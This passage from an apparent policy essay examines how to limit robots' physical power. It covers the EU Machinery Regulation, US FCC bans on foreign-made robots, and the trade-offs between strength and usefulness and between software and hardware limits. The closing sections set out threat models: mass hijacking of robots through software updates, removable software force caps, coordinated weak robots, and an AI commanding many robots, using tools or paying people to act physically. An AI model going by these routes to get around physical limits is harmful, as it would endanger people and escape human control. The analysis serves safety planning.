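The European Union's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 and applying from January 2027, is broader. Perlo and colleagues report that it covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and forbids them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This limit works for a robot that stacks boxes in one aisle, but if the defined task is "housework" and the space is a whole house, the rule permits nearly everything the robot can physically do. The regulation has exceptions for driverless cars and aerial drones.

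Perlo and colleagues find three main gaps in the rules of the EU, Britain and the United States. First, nobody has a good way to certify a robot that can go almost anywhere, and laboratories that test locks and materials aren't equipped to judge one. Second, there are few reliable tests of how safely such robots behave. Third, it is unclear who should monitor them after sale. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting it means steering it, updating it or something else.

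They also say that two EU laws contradict each other about how long to keep safety records, because one requires a year and the other at least six months. This seems a minor problem, since keeping them for a year would satisfy both.

They recommend that governments require safety tests before sale, with stricter ones for riskier machines, and settle who is liable when a robot hurts someone. Liability could partly replace a strength limit, because a manufacturer that had to pay whenever its robot broke someone's arm would have a reason to fit weaker motors wherever a job allowed it. But this works only if a court can tell whether the manufacturer, the owner or the company that wrote the latest software was at fault.

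### America's limits on imported robots

The United States has restricted robots based on where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, and cites hacking, spying and dependence on foreign suppliers as its reasons.

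The ban covers only unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026), although the FCC can also withdraw earlier authorisations. Foreign manufacturers can apply for exemptions. By late October, the exempted products included a robotic floor cleaner and several kinds of automated vehicle, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). On 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over robots and said tariffs might follow, as Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports.

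Under these rules, foreign robots need an exemption and American ones don't, regardless of their strength or speed. The rules do address one of RAND's concerns, that a foreign government might take control of robots its companies had sold. But robots that the FCC had already authorised can receive software updates until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Those updates are needed to fix known security holes, but they are also the route that RAND fears an attacker would use.

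The ban probably won't reduce the world's supply of robots much either. A Morningstar analyst quoted in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) expects it to protect American companies from cheap competition without materially slowing China's development of humanoids.

### Strength is often what buyers pay for

A robot that lifts a 75-kilogram patient out of bed has to push upwards with about 740 newtons, more than five times ISO's limit for squeezing a chest. The force is safe if the robot spreads it over the patient's back and thighs, but any robot strong enough to lift the patient could also crush someone.

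Making the robot slow solves part of the problem. A car jack can lift a tonne, but it moves so slowly that hardly anyone is afraid of it. If a robot raises a 50-kilogram load at 0.25 metres per second, the load has less than 2 joules of kinetic energy. A slow machine can still trap somebody, so it also needs to detect resistance and let go. Slowness also costs money, since the robot takes four seconds to lift the load one metre.

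Weak motors can also make a legged robot more dangerous, because it needs quick, forceful steps to recover from a stumble. Mint describes two designs meant to reduce the danger from falls. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid will collapse onto itself rather than topple sideways if it can't regain its balance. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery and electronics, and says the robot won't fall. Wheels seem better on a flat floor, since the robot can then have weaker motors without falling more often, but they are less useful in a house with stairs.

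Some manufacturers have found buyers for gentle robots. Cobot's wheeled machines push carts in hospitals at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. This voluntary restraint works as long as more strength wouldn't make the robots more useful, as it probably would on a building site.

### Limits in software and limits in metal

Musk said people would be able to escape Tesla's robot "at a mechanical level, at a physical level". The wording matters because many limits exist only in software. For example, a program can limit a motor's strength by capping its current. Anyone who can change the program can remove the cap, which makes the robot stronger immediately, at least until its motors overheat.

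Building robots stronger than their tasks require lets companies use one motor in several models and helps the robots catch their balance. But anyone who hijacks such a robot can use the extra strength too.

A smaller motor or a clutch that slips under a heavy load is harder to bypass than a software limit, because somebody has to open the robot and replace the part. Suppose this took four hours per robot. Upgrading a million robots would then take 4 million hours, or about a year's work for 2,000 people, while a software update could reach most of them overnight. Physical limits therefore protect much better against a sudden mass hijacking than against a determined owner modifying one robot.

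Limiting the onboard computer works in a similar way, but it may not last as long as limiting the size of the motors. A chip that is too small for a human-level AI today may be large enough in a few years if engineers learn to run the same AI on less hardware.

### Many weak robots and the tools they can use

Musk's test assumes one person and one robot. Four robots that can each lift 20 kilograms could together carry off an 80-kilogram adult, and people can't run away from robots that block every exit.

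A strength limit could lead to more robots. If it makes each one a quarter as effective in a fight but also halves the price, the same budget buys twice as many, and under Lanchester's square law the force is as strong as before. In a narrow corridor, where the linear law applies, it would be half as strong. Limits on individual bodies would therefore need to be paired with a limit on how many robots one owner, or one AI, can control at once.

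Weak robots can also use strong machines. A robot that moves at 5 miles per hour and can turn a steering wheel could drive a lorry, just as a frail person can. People's power comes largely from tools, and an equally intelligent robot with a human-strength body could use the same tools unless someone restricted its access. RAND's proposals to keep robots away from hazardous sites and to ban armed civilian robots address this problem better than limiting their strength would.

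Limiting robots' physical abilities is most useful against accidents and against a single robot that attacks someone or won't release them. It also makes a mass hijacking less deadly, particularly in homes, where no guards or fences protect people. It does little to stop a robot from spying on its household, and nothing to stop an AI from paying people to do physical work for it. Armies also have no reason to limit their own robots, which would be the ones most likely to fight people.
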